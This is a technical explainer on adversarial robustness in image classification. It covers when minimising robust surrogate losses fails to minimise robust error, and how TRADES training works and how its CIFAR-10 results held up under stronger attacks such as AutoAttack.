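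## When minimising a robust surrogate misses the lowest robust error

With a calibrated loss and a rich enough family of models, minimising the surrogate risk also minimises the natural error. Adversarial training minimises the robust surrogate risk, which is the average over all examples of the highest loss in the perturbation ball, but the same conditions do not guarantee that this minimises the robust error. A loss is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose robust surrogate risk approaches its lowest value also has a robust error that approaches its lowest value. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss has this property.

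### A minimal surrogate risk with every input wrong

In the standard counterexample, both classes are spread uniformly over the same ball of radius ε, and η = 1/2 at every input. A one-dimensional version is a batch of smudged ones and sevens with top strokes between 4 and 5.6 mm long. Every length is equally common and equally likely to belong to either digit. With ε = 0.8 mm, an attacker can change any of these strokes to 4.8 mm, the centre of the range.

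Suppose the machine gives every length a score of 1/n, except for 4.8 mm, which gets −1/n.

- An attacker can change any seven to 4.8 mm, where the machine reads it as a one.
- The machine already reads ones of every other length as sevens, and an attacker can move a one of exactly 4.8 mm to any of those lengths.

The robust error is therefore 100% for every n. A classifier that always predicts "seven" has a robust error of 50%, and no classifier can do better, because both labels are equally likely for every input even before the attack.

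The worst margin an attacker can produce is −1/n for every digit, so the robust surrogate risk is φ(−1/n).

| n | Robust exponential risk | Robust hinge risk | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.718 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.105 | 1.1 | 100% |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.01 | 100% |
| Lowest value for any classifier | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Both risks approach 1, which is φ(0) for these losses. No classifier can have a lower robust surrogate risk, because that risk is never below the ordinary surrogate risk, and a convex loss has a conditional risk of at least φ(0) where η = 1/2.

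The same problem arises with an ordinary threshold, without an odd score at a single point. The score (x − 4.8)/n puts the threshold at 4.8 mm. An attacker can shorten practically every seven to below the threshold and lengthen practically every one to above it, so the robust error is again 100%, while the robust hinge risk is 1 + 0.8/n. Dividing any bounded score function by a large enough number also brings the risk close to its minimum without changing the predictions. A surrogate risk near the minimum on this batch is therefore evidence of almost nothing about the classifier's predictions.

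When both classes are equally likely at an input, the choice of prediction does not affect ordinary classification error, because either label is wrong half the time. Under attack, the error is still one half if the prediction is the same across all allowed perturbations, but it rises to one if the attacker can move the input across the decision boundary. A convex loss favours scores near zero on examples with uncertain labels, and such scores can have either sign with almost no change in the loss.

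### Which losses avoid the failure

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, worked out exactly which losses are adversarially consistent. Their result covers the same losses as Frank's test for natural error, which requires H(η) to be below φ(0) at every η other than 1/2. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

H(1/2) < φ(0)

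where H(1/2), which they write as C\*_φ(1/2), is the lowest conditional risk at an input whose label is a coin toss. Even for a coin toss, then, some non-zero score has to be cheaper than a score of zero.

Convexity rules this out in one line. For every score α,

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(½α − ½α) = φ(0)

The left side is the conditional risk at η = 1/2, so its lowest value is φ(0), reached at α = 0.

The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(1 − m/ρ, 0)), meets the condition. It is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays there. A score of ρ gives a loss of 0 with one label and 1 with the other, averaging 1/2, whereas a score of zero gives a loss of 1 with either label. The shifted sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)) with τ above zero, also meets the condition. Its average over the two labels approaches 1/2 as the score grows, but φ(0) is greater than 1/2.

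| Loss | φ(0) | H(1/2) | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1 − tanh(m) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The loss in the third row is calibrated and not convex, but it still fails. Its values at α and −α always add up to 2, so when both labels are equally likely, every score, including zero, has the same expected loss.

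The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 separates the good classifier from the bad ones on the smudged digits. The robust ρ-margin risk is 1 for scores of 1/n and −1/n, for every n, and 1/2 for a constant score of 1.

The condition is sufficient because it penalises scores near zero. Frank and Niles-Weed show that when it holds, every score in some interval around zero has an expected loss at least a fixed amount above the minimum, whatever η is. A classifier whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum can therefore have only a few scores in that interval at the points where an optimal attack puts the data. If an attacker can still flip a prediction by moving the input elsewhere, the score has to cross the interval and the loss rises by a fixed amount, so these flips keep the surrogate risk away from its minimum.

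For the ρ-margin loss, they also prove that the excess robust error is at most the excess robust ρ-margin risk, so an excess risk of 0.01 allows at most 1 percentage point of excess robust error. In the proof, the robust ρ-margin risk is at least the robust error because the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss. The lowest conditional ρ-margin risk is the probability of the less likely label, just as for the 0-1 loss, which makes the lowest robust ρ-margin risk equal to the lowest robust error. Subtracting these equal minimums from the two sides of the inequality gives the bound.

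The ρ-margin loss has this guarantee but is harder to optimise. It is flat for all negative margins, so an example on the wrong side of the boundary contributes zero gradient.

### Linear models and a corrected proof

When the classifier is linear, the same conflict appears in a simpler form. If the weights have length 1, the score is the signed distance to the boundary, and an attacker with Euclidean radius ε can lower the margin by at most ε. The robust 0-1 loss is then the ordinary 0-1 loss shifted by ε, equal to 1 whenever the margin is ε or less. Bao and colleagues proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for this shifted loss. When η is close to 1/2, scores close to zero have a low expected convex loss, but every score between −ε and ε counts as an error for both labels.

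Some non-convex losses are calibrated for robust error, including a shifted ramp loss, which has the same shape as the ρ-margin loss. In an illustration with ε = 0.1, Bao and colleagues fitted one linear classifier with this loss and another with a shifted hinge loss. The hinge classifier made fewer mistakes on unmodified inputs, but 10.4% of the inputs lay within 0.1 of its boundary, compared with 1.2% for the ramp classifier.

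The 2020 version of this work contained two errors. It defined calibration using the lowest conditional risk over all models and all inputs together, instead of separately at each input. It also stated that a calibrated loss is always consistent. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) disproved this with a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. Calibration guarantees consistency only under an extra condition, roughly that a single model in the family can come close to the best score at every input. Restricted families such as linear models can violate this condition.

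Bao and colleagues rewrote the paper as a corrigendum. The result on convex losses still holds with minor changes to the proof, and they added a positive result, that convex losses can be calibrated for linear models under Massart's noise condition. They list as an open problem the full conditions under which robust learning is consistent for such model families. Awasthi and colleagues gave sufficient conditions for linear models, but the corrected simulations also suggest consistency on two data sets that do not meet those conditions.

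### Which data cause the failure

The counterexample needs an unusual distribution, in which both labels are equally likely for every input. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) determined for which other distributions minimising a robust surrogate can miss the lowest robust error.

An adversarial Bayes classifier has the lowest possible robust error. On the smudged digits, "always one" and "always seven" are both adversarial Bayes classifiers. Frank calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every classifier that matches them wherever they agree is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. The two constant classifiers never agree, so they would be equivalent only if every classifier were an adversarial Bayes classifier. They are not equivalent, because some classifiers that predict both labels, such as the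 threshold at 4.8 mm, have a robust error of 100%.

Frank's theorem applies when the inputs have a probability density and the loss is calibrated and satisfies H(1/2) = φ(0), as all the usual convex losses do. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for a given distribution if and only if all of that distribution's adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

Suppose the attacker moves each example by at most ε, knowing its label, before the classifier is chosen to suit the moved data. An optimal attack maximises the Bayes error of the moved data, and this maximum equals the lowest robust error by a minimax theorem. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when, after some optimal attack, the points where both classes are equally likely have probability zero.

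This condition covers both label uncertainty and distance to the other class. The smudged digits have uncertain labels from the start, so an optimal attacker can leave them where they are. On the alternating stripes every label is certain, but an attacker can move each negative input and its paired positive input to the same point, where both labels are equally likely. Minimising the robust hinge risk can then fail to minimise robust error. If the Bayes classifier for the stripes has scores of 1/n and −1/n, its robust hinge risk is 1 + 1/n, which approaches the lowest possible value of 1 as n grows. The risk can't fall below 1 because the hinge losses of each pair add up to at least 2 at their shared point. The classifier's robust error stays at 100%, twice the lowest possible value.

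For a less artificial example, suppose the stroke lengths of ones and sevens are normally distributed, with means of 3 mm and 7 mm and standard deviations of 1 mm, and the two digits are equally common.

- With ε = 0.8 mm, the optimal attack lengthens every one and shortens every seven by 0.8 mm, which moves the means to 3.8 and 6.2 mm. The classes are then equally likely only at exactly 5 mm, a single length with no share of the data. A calibrated convex loss is adversarially consistent here.
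- With ε = 2.5 mm, an attacker can move both curves to a mean of 5 mm, so that they coincide and every label is a coin toss. The lowest robust error is 50%. The score (x − 5)/n brings the robust hinge risk as close to its minimum as one likes, with a robust error of 69%.

In general, consistency holds for two such curves when ε is less than half the distance between the means. For two bell curves with the same mean and different spreads, it holds at every ε.

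The failure cannot occur when the lowest robust error is zero, because no attack can then create a tie. Every calibrated loss is therefore adversarially consistent on the cleaned image collections that Yang and colleagues measured, where the classes are more than 2ε apart.

Frank cites a distribution on which the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique for any ε above zero, however small, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. She expects the adversarial classifier to be unique for well-behaved distributions when ε is small enough, but nobody has proved this in general. Existing methods for checking uniqueness work mainly for one-dimensional inputs, and the theory does not yet cover more than two classes.

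### Bounds on the excess robust error

Consistency describes only the limit of training. In 2025 Frank added upper bounds on the excess robust error before that limit, when the robust surrogate risk is still S above its lowest value. The form of the bounds depends on how uncertain the labels are after an optimal attack. In the table, η\* is the label probability after that attack.

| Condition | Losses it covers | Bound on excess robust error |
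|---|---|---|
| The lowest robust error is zero | Any with φ(0) > 0 | S / φ(0) |
| abs(2η\* − 1) is at least θ₀ | Calibrated, including convex | 2.62 × S / ψ(θ₀) |
| None | Adversarially consistent | 2.62 × S / (φ(0) − H(1/2)) |
| No share of the data has η\* = 1/2 | Calibrated, with H(1/2) = φ(0) | A curve that depends on how common near-ties are |

The bound in the top row follows from the definitions. Wherever an attacker can cause an error, the margin can reach zero or less, so the highest loss in the ball is at least φ(0).

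The next row uses Massart's condition, applied to the attacked data. With ε = 0.8 mm, the condition holds for the original four stroke lengths because they are too far apart for an attacker to bring together. Leaving them unchanged is an optimal attack, and θ₀ is 0.2. For the exponential loss, this gives a multiplier of about 130. An excess robust risk of 0.0001 therefore allows at most 1.3 percentage points of excess robust error, but an excess robust risk of 0.01 gives no guarantee. The corresponding bound for natural error has a multiplier of 9.9.

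The constant (3 + √5)/2, about 2.62, comes from the inputs on which the optimal attack fails but some other perturbation succeeds. If the score at the optimal attack's point is well on the correct side of zero, the loss must rise noticeably between that point and the successful perturbation. If the score there is only just on the correct side, that is too small a margin for an input with a clear label, which itself adds to the surrogate risk. Frank sets the dividing line between the two cases to balance their bounds. The result is probably not the best possible, because for the ρ-margin loss the general formula gives a multiplier of 5.2, while the multiplier of 1 proved in 2023 is enough.

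Only the bound in the last row applies to convex losses when near-ties of every degree occur, as they do with overlapping bell curves. It goes to zero as S does, but very slowly. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, means 1.4 apart and ε = 0.2, Frank's formula for the exponential loss guarantees an excess robust error below 100% only when S is below about 0.0000002. This threshold is so low partly because of a factor of 6 that Frank attributes to her method of proof.

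It is also unknown what the original data must look like for the labels to stay clear after an attack. Massart's condition on the original data is not enough, since the stripes satisfy it in its strongest form and still have only ties after the attack. The bounds don't give the number of training examples a learner needs to reduce S.

### TRADES on the same counterexample

TRADES does not minimise the robust surrogate risk, so these results do not apply to it directly. Its behaviour on the smudged digits can be calculated for the exponential loss, where the objective is the average of

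cosh(f(x)) + max over x′ within ε of x of exp(−f(x)f(x′)/λ)

The first term is the ordinary loss averaged over the two equally likely labels, and the second is the TRADES penalty.

If a sign change is within reach of x, the attacker can make the product f(x)f(x′) zero or negative, so the penalty is at least 1. Since cosh is never below 1, the input contributes a term of at least 2 to the average. If every input has a sign change within reach, the classifier's objective is therefore at least 2, however close to zero its scores are.

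A constant score c gives the objective cosh(c) + exp(−c²/λ). For small c this is about 2 + c²(1/2 − 1/λ), which is below 2 whenever λ is below 2. With λ = 1, the best constant is c = 0.77 and the objective is 1.86. No other classifier can do better, because the attacker can always leave x unchanged.

So with λ below 2, minimising the TRADES objective leads to the lowest robust error on these data. The gap between 1.86 and 2 also bounds the excess robust error. With λ = 1, if the objective is 0.01 above its minimum, at most 7.4% of inputs have a reachable sign change. The robust error at each of these inputs rises from 1/2 to 1, so the excess is at most 3.7 percentage points. With λ at 2 or above, the lowest value of the objective is exactly 2, and scores of 1/n and −1/n approach it as n grows, so minimising the objective can again miss the lowest robust error.

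This example covers only one distribution and one loss, so it doesn't establish a general theorem. The form of the penalty also matters. The usual version for many classes penalises changes in the predicted probabilities instead of changes of sign. If that version is used with two classes, scores of 1/n and −1/n give probabilities that approach 1/2 everywhere as n grows. The penalty then approaches zero and the cross-entropy approaches its minimum, whatever the penalty's weight, while the robust error stays at 100%.

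### Attackers that maximise a surrogate

So far the attacker has used the same loss as the classifier. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* because, with more than two classes, the classifier may get the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy right even if another perturbation in the ball would fool it.

For example, suppose the machine also has to recognise fours, and an attacker can perturb a seven in two ways:

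| Perturbation | P(one) | P(four) | P(seven) | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.92 | Seven |
| B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 | One |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so an attacker who maximises it chooses A and causes no error. Training then uses A rather than B, where the model makes a mistake. With two classes this cannot happen if the attacker finds the true maximum, because the loss is always highest where the margin is lowest.

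Cross-entropy and classification error can disagree more as the number of classes grows. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, about 0.69, while a correct one can have a cross-entropy close to the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

An error anywhere in the ball means a maximum cross-entropy of at least log 2, so the average maximum divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the robust error. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that the surrogate voids all guarantees on the robustness of the trained classifier is therefore too strong if it refers to the value of the loss. Their objection holds for the perturbation that the attacker supplies for training.

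Their remedy gives the attacker and the classifier separate objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The attacker looks for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the largest lead over the true one, which finds an error whenever one exists. The classifier then minimises an ordinary surrogate loss at that perturbation. The resulting algorithm, BETA, matched and sometimes beat the best existing attacks. As a training method, it achieved robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which robust error on new images rises as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Robey's thesis, likewise describes BETA's robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive. Correcting the attacker's objective has therefore not yet produced a clear gain in robust accuracy.

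### Comparing two given models

Even an adversarially consistent loss can rank two models wrongly, because consistency concerns classifiers whose expected loss is close to the minimum, and most comparisons involve models that are not. Suppose models P and Q each give scores that are constant within each perturbation ball. P has a margin of 0.001 on every example. Q has a margin of −0.001 on 99% of examples and 1 on the rest.

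| Model | Robust error | Robust hinge risk | Robust ρ-margin risk, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Q | 99% | 0.991 | 0.990 |

Both losses prefer Q. Further training would remove the problem, since multiplying P's scores by 1,000 brings both of its risks to zero.

Le and colleagues prove that such reversals are unavoidable, because a loss ranks all pairs of models by robust error on every data set only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each label. For a broad class of losses that includes cross-entropy and hinge, they show that at every ε above zero, a model with a robust error arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower robust surrogate risk than a model with zero robust error. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy had the higher classification error.

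Their theorems cover a wider family of attacks, in which the attacker has a budget for the whole data set, measured by the Wasserstein distance. The distance's exponent p determines how the attacker can divide the budget. When p is infinite, every image has the usual limit ε. When p = 2, only the root-mean-square change has to stay within ε, so the attacker can leave images far from the decision boundary unchanged and use more of the budget on images that a moderate change would move across it.

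To measure robust error under such a budget, Le and colleagues look for the nearest misclassified point to each image, then divide the budget to cause as many errors as possible. On one CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, their search reduced accuracy from 84.6% on unperturbed images to 25.2% with p = 2. An earlier attack for the same kind of budget, which returns one perturbed version of each image, reduced it to 46.7%. Under the usual limit for every image, AutoAttack was still stronger, reducing accuracy to 55.5%, compared with 58.5% for the new search.

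## How TRADES is trained and how its results have held up

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network gives each image ten probabilities that add up to 1. For this case Zhang and colleagues keep the form of the two-class objective, an ordinary loss plus a penalty, but build both parts from cross-entropy:

average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x), the clean prediction, is the list of probabilities for the unmodified image, and f(x′) is the list for a perturbed version. The first part is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The penalty uses the clean prediction as the label for the perturbed image.

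### One training step

Each update uses a small batch of images and has four stages:

1. Compute the clean prediction for each image in the batch.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
3. Take K steps of PGD. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that takes the perturbed prediction further from the clean one.
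4. Hold the perturbed images fixed and change the network's parameters once, in the direction that lowers the clean loss plus the weighted penalty, averaged over the batch.

The noise in stage 2 is only about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, but the attack cannot start without it. The divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions is smallest when the two images are identical, so its gradient there is zero and a step that follows the gradient's sign leaves the image unchanged. Suppose there are two classes and the clean prediction gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. The slope of the divergence is zero when the perturbed prediction also gives it 0.9, and about −0.01 when the perturbed prediction gives it 0.899. Because stage 3 uses only the sign of the gradient, even this small slope produces a full-sized step. Standard adversarial training compares the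 perturbed prediction with the label instead, so its gradient is generally not zero at the clean image.

For their main CIFAR-10 results, Zhang and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | WRN-34-10, a wide residual network |
| Perturbation radius | ε = 0.031 under ℓ∞, just below 8/255 |
| Attack during training | K = 10 steps of 0.007 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 128 images |
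| Length of training | 100 passes through the training images |
| Penalty weight 1/λ | 1 or 6 |

A pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit on the fifth step, which leaves five steps for corrections. Zhang and colleagues expect that a more thorough search would give a better defence. But every attack step needs its own gradient computation, and they say adversarial training in general takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

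Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, includes stages 2 and 3 as a separate attack with the same noise and, by default, ten steps of size 2/255. The attack needs no labels because it uses the network's prediction on the clean input instead.

### Cross-entropy or KL divergence

The paper describes the penalty as cross-entropy, but the released code and most later work use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the clean prediction and q the perturbed one, the two are:

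- cross-entropy: −Σ p·log q
- KL divergence: Σ p·log(p/q)

Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p, which measures how spread out the clean prediction is. The attack in stage 3 cannot change the clean prediction, so it finds the same perturbations with either penalty. The parameter update in stage 4 can change the clean prediction, and the entropy term pushes the network towards more confident scores because entropy is lowest when the prediction is certain. For example, if the clean prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and no perturbation changes it, the KL penalty is zero, but the cross-entropy penalty is 0.325, or 1.95 at a weight of 6.

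The choice of penalty also affects how closely training follows the theorem behind TRADES. With two classes, the cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.69, whenever a perturbation changes the predicted class, so the cross-entropy penalty divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the boundary error. The KL divergence gives no such bound. If a perturbation moves the probability of the correct class from 0.501 to 0.499, the prediction becomes wrong, but the divergence is only 0.000008.

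On the smudged digits, where both labels are equally likely, the objective with the KL penalty can come arbitrarily close to its minimum even if an attacker can flip every prediction. With the cross-entropy penalty and a weight of 6, a digit whose prediction an attacker can flip has a loss of at least 7 × log 2 = 4.85, averaged over the two labels. A constant prediction of (0.9, 0.1) has an average loss of 3.15, so a classifier cannot minimize this objective if an attacker can flip all of its predictions.

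Papers also differ in which prediction comes first in the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues note that one can swap the two, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed prediction first. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the same penalty weight can have a different effect when the order changes. For a clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and a perturbed one of (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.23 with the clean prediction first, as is usual, and 0.31 with the perturbed prediction first. If the perturbed prediction is (0.01, 0.99), putting the clean prediction first gives the larger value, 3.82 against 2.22.

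### The loss on one image

Take those predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), with the correct class first, and use the KL penalty in the usual order.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | −log 0.9 | 0.105 |
| KL divergence | 0.9·log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.4) | 0.226 |
| TRADES loss, weight 1 | 0.105 + 0.226 | 0.33 |
| TRADES loss, weight 6 | 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 | 1.46 |
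| Standard adversarial training loss | −log 0.6 | 0.51 |

The network predicts the correct class for both images, so neither counts as an error. But at a weight of 6, the penalty makes up 93% of the TRADES loss, and the total TRADES loss is nearly three times the loss in standard adversarial training. TRADES has the lower loss when the weight is below about 1.8.

Training can reduce the penalty by making the network more confident on the perturbed image or less confident on the clean one. If the clean prediction fell to (0.7, 0.3) and the perturbed prediction stayed the same, the TRADES loss at a weight of 6 would drop from 1.46 to 0.49. The standard loss would stay at 0.51 because it does not use the clean prediction. A large penalty weight therefore favors low confidence even on images the network classifies correctly.

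Doubling a small change in the predicted probability roughly quadruples the KL penalty. With a clean probability of 0.9, a perturbed probability of 0.89 gives a divergence of 0.0005, and 0.88 gives 0.0020. In *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) expanded both training objectives for small perturbations. Each is approximately an ordinary loss, which determines where the boundary goes, plus a term that smooths the network's output by discouraging steep changes. They found this smoothing stronger in TRADES.

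### What each method compares

Adversarial logit pairing, a method from 2018, also trains a network to produce similar outputs for clean and perturbed images. Logits are the scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities.

| Method | Compared with the label | Compared with each other | What the attack maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Perturbed prediction | Nothing | Loss on the label |
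| Adversarial logit pairing | Clean and perturbed predictions | Clean and perturbed logits, by Euclidean distance | Loss on the label |
| TRADES | Clean prediction | Clean and perturbed probabilities, by cross-entropy or KL | Divergence from the clean prediction |

The attacks differ most on images that the network misclassifies. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.2, 0.8), again with the correct class first, and some perturbation changes it to (0.6, 0.4). An attack that maximises the loss on the label would avoid this perturbation, because the perturbation corrects the mistake. The TRADES attack may choose it, because the divergence between the two predictions is 0.33, and the penalty then discourages the correction. Only the clean loss, 1.61 here, pushes the network towards the right class.

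Euclidean distance and KL divergence also differ on confident predictions. Suppose a perturbation lowers the logit of the correct class by 1.8 and leaves the only other logit at zero. The Euclidean distance is 1.8 wherever the drop starts. The KL divergence is about 0.23 if the logit falls from 2.2 to 0.4, but only 0.00015 if it falls from 10 to 8.2, because the probability of the correct class stays close to 1. Logit pairing therefore penalises many changes that barely affect the probabilities.

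On the TRADES code page, Zhang, Yu and colleagues give a different reason for preferring their method. They write that their theory requires a calibrated loss in the penalty, whereas logit pairing uses the Euclidean distance. This argument is weaker for the KL version that their code uses, because both the KL divergence and the Euclidean distance can be almost zero when a perturbation moves a prediction just across the boundary.

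### The results of 2019

Zhang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD and a step size of 0.003. In the table, the boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% | 40.3 points |
| Clean and perturbed losses combined, without pairing | 85.25% | 45.89% | 39.4 points |
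| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 39.5 points |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 28.3 points |

At a weight of 1, TRADES had slightly higher natural and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training. At a weight of 6, it gained 9.6 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.4 points of natural accuracy, because boundary error fell by much more than natural error rose. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, TRADES barely improved robust accuracy, reaching 96.07% under 40 steps of PGD compared with 96.01% for standard adversarial training.

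Zhang and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes perturbations on one network and uses them against another. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network with weight 1 had 87.60% accuracy against perturbations from an ordinary network and 70.14% against perturbations from an adversarially trained one. A network trained with their own version of standard adversarial training had 84.39% accuracy against perturbations from an ordinary network and 66.00% against perturbations from the TRADES network. These attacks are much weaker than a direct attack on either network.

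TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against nearly 2,000 submissions. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and attackers could see only the predicted label. The organisers scored each defence by the average Euclidean size of the smallest perturbations that fooled it, and the TRADES entry beat the runner-up by 11.41%.

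### The same network under stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues published the CIFAR-10 network trained with a weight of 6 and invited others to attack it. Its natural accuracy is 84.92%. The figures come from their code page and the AutoAttack paper by Croce and Hein.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack, as run in 2019 | 81.24% |
| One gradient step | 61.06% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 59.43% |
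| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack | 55.28% |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | 53.08% |
| EWR-PGD, best entry on the code page, December 2020 | 52.92% |

The robust error of this network is therefore at least 47.1%, up from the 43.4% found in the original 20-step test. Running PGD for fifty times as many steps lowered the network's accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Changing the attack's loss lowered it more. One of the attacks in AutoAttack tries nine wrong classes in turn and measures the correct class's lead over each. This attack alone reduced accuracy to 53.10%, almost as low as the full set of attacks did.

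TRADES kept most of its lead over standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. The attack reduced the accuracy of the network trained by Mądry and colleagues to 44.04% at a radius of 8/255, marginally larger than the one used for TRADES. The lead was therefore 9.0 points, compared with 9.6 under 20-step PGD.

Much of that lead may come from other training choices, though. Croce and Hein also tested a network that Rice and colleagues (2020) had trained with standard adversarial training and stopped early, before robust overfitting set in. It had a natural accuracy of 85.34% and kept 53.42% under AutoAttack at 8/255, slightly better than TRADES on both measures. The comparison is not exact, because that network was twice as wide. But it shows that standard adversarial training can match the original TRADES result, and that someone comparing published networks can confuse the effect of the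 loss with that of the training schedule.

The 3.5-point drop in accuracy between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack does not look like a result of gradient masking. If it were, an attack that doesn't use gradients should do better than one that does. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was weaker on the TRADES network than every gradient-based attack in AutoAttack. On another published CIFAR-10 defence, it was stronger than the gradient-based cross-entropy attack, reducing accuracy to 20.44% compared with 39.99%.

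On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack against TRADES, leaving 92.97% accuracy, compared with 93.58% for the best gradient-based attack. The same ordering held for nearly all the MNIST networks Croce and Hein tested. Zhang and colleagues first measured 96.07% for the TRADES MNIST network, and the best attack listed on the code page lowers that to 92.46%.

### Training runs that only look robust

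Li and colleagues (2024) examined how often TRADES produces a good network, which a test of one published network cannot show. They trained networks with TRADES under different settings and compared accuracy under ten steps of PGD with accuracy under AutoAttack. In some unstable runs, accuracy was much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, so the PGD test overestimated the network's robustness.

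Such a gap can mislead researchers during training. They usually keep the version of a network with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, which can lead them to choose an unstable run over a sound one.

Li and colleagues found that such runs were more likely with:

- a smaller penalty weight;
- a smaller batch size;
- a larger learning rate;
- more classes in the data set.

They attribute the problem to gradient masking. In TRADES this affects training as well as testing, because stage 3 uses the same kind of gradient steps to find the perturbations that change a prediction most. If those steps miss them, the penalty is small even though the prediction is unstable, and the update in stage 4 does little to correct it.

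To detect the failure, they used a score called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further the attack could have raised the loss. Under ℓ∞, it is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, minus the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its gradient. For a single pixel with ε = 0.031 and a gradient of 2, the score is 0.062 − 0.062 = 0 if the attack has moved the pixel all the way in the direction that raises the loss, and 0.062 if the pixel has not moved. A high score means that the attack stopped short of a maximum or that the loss surface bends sharply.

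Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, which led Li and colleagues to propose adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs when the FOSC score exceeds a threshold. They also recommend using safer settings, or retraining if a run is unstable.

The earlier *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the clean loss dominates TRADES early in training, and argues that its gradients should therefore be relatively stable. This is compatible with the later finding, because stable gradients at the start do not rule out a failure later. The 2021 paper's bound on how quickly the gradients can change also depends on an extra assumption about the KL divergence, so it cannot show that TRADES is more stable than standard adversarial training.

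There is little later evidence for the finding. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, repeats the explanation that certain training settings cause masking in TRADES, and describes the wider question of gradient masking as "still evolving". It does not replicate the result, so the evidence for how often runs are unstable comes mainly from the 2024 experiments.

A related failure is better documented in adversarial training with a single attack step. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how robustness to PGD can collapse to nearly zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy against the one-step attack rises sharply. The network learns to lower the loss where the fixed step lands, but the loss stays high elsewhere in the perturbation ball. TRADES normally takes ten steps, so this does not confirm the finding of Li and colleagues, but it shows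 how a network can adapt to the attack used in training.

Teymourian and colleagues also tested the TRADES KL term as a warning sign of this collapse. In one CIFAR-10 run, their measure, which compares the directions of two successive gradients, began to fall at about batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the one-step and PGD accuracies visibly separated. The KL term reacted later than their measure, so a jump in the KL term may come too late to prevent the collapse.

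### TRADES as a baseline and as a training loss

TRADES is still a common point of comparison. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) tested a new attack against four defences, including TRADES, which it retrained from the official code on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. The attack was effective against all four, although TRADES protected better than defensive distillation, an older defence that trains a network on another network's softened predictions.

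*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that AutoAttack is now the standard benchmark. The baseline for new methods is therefore TRADES's 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, not the original 56.61%.

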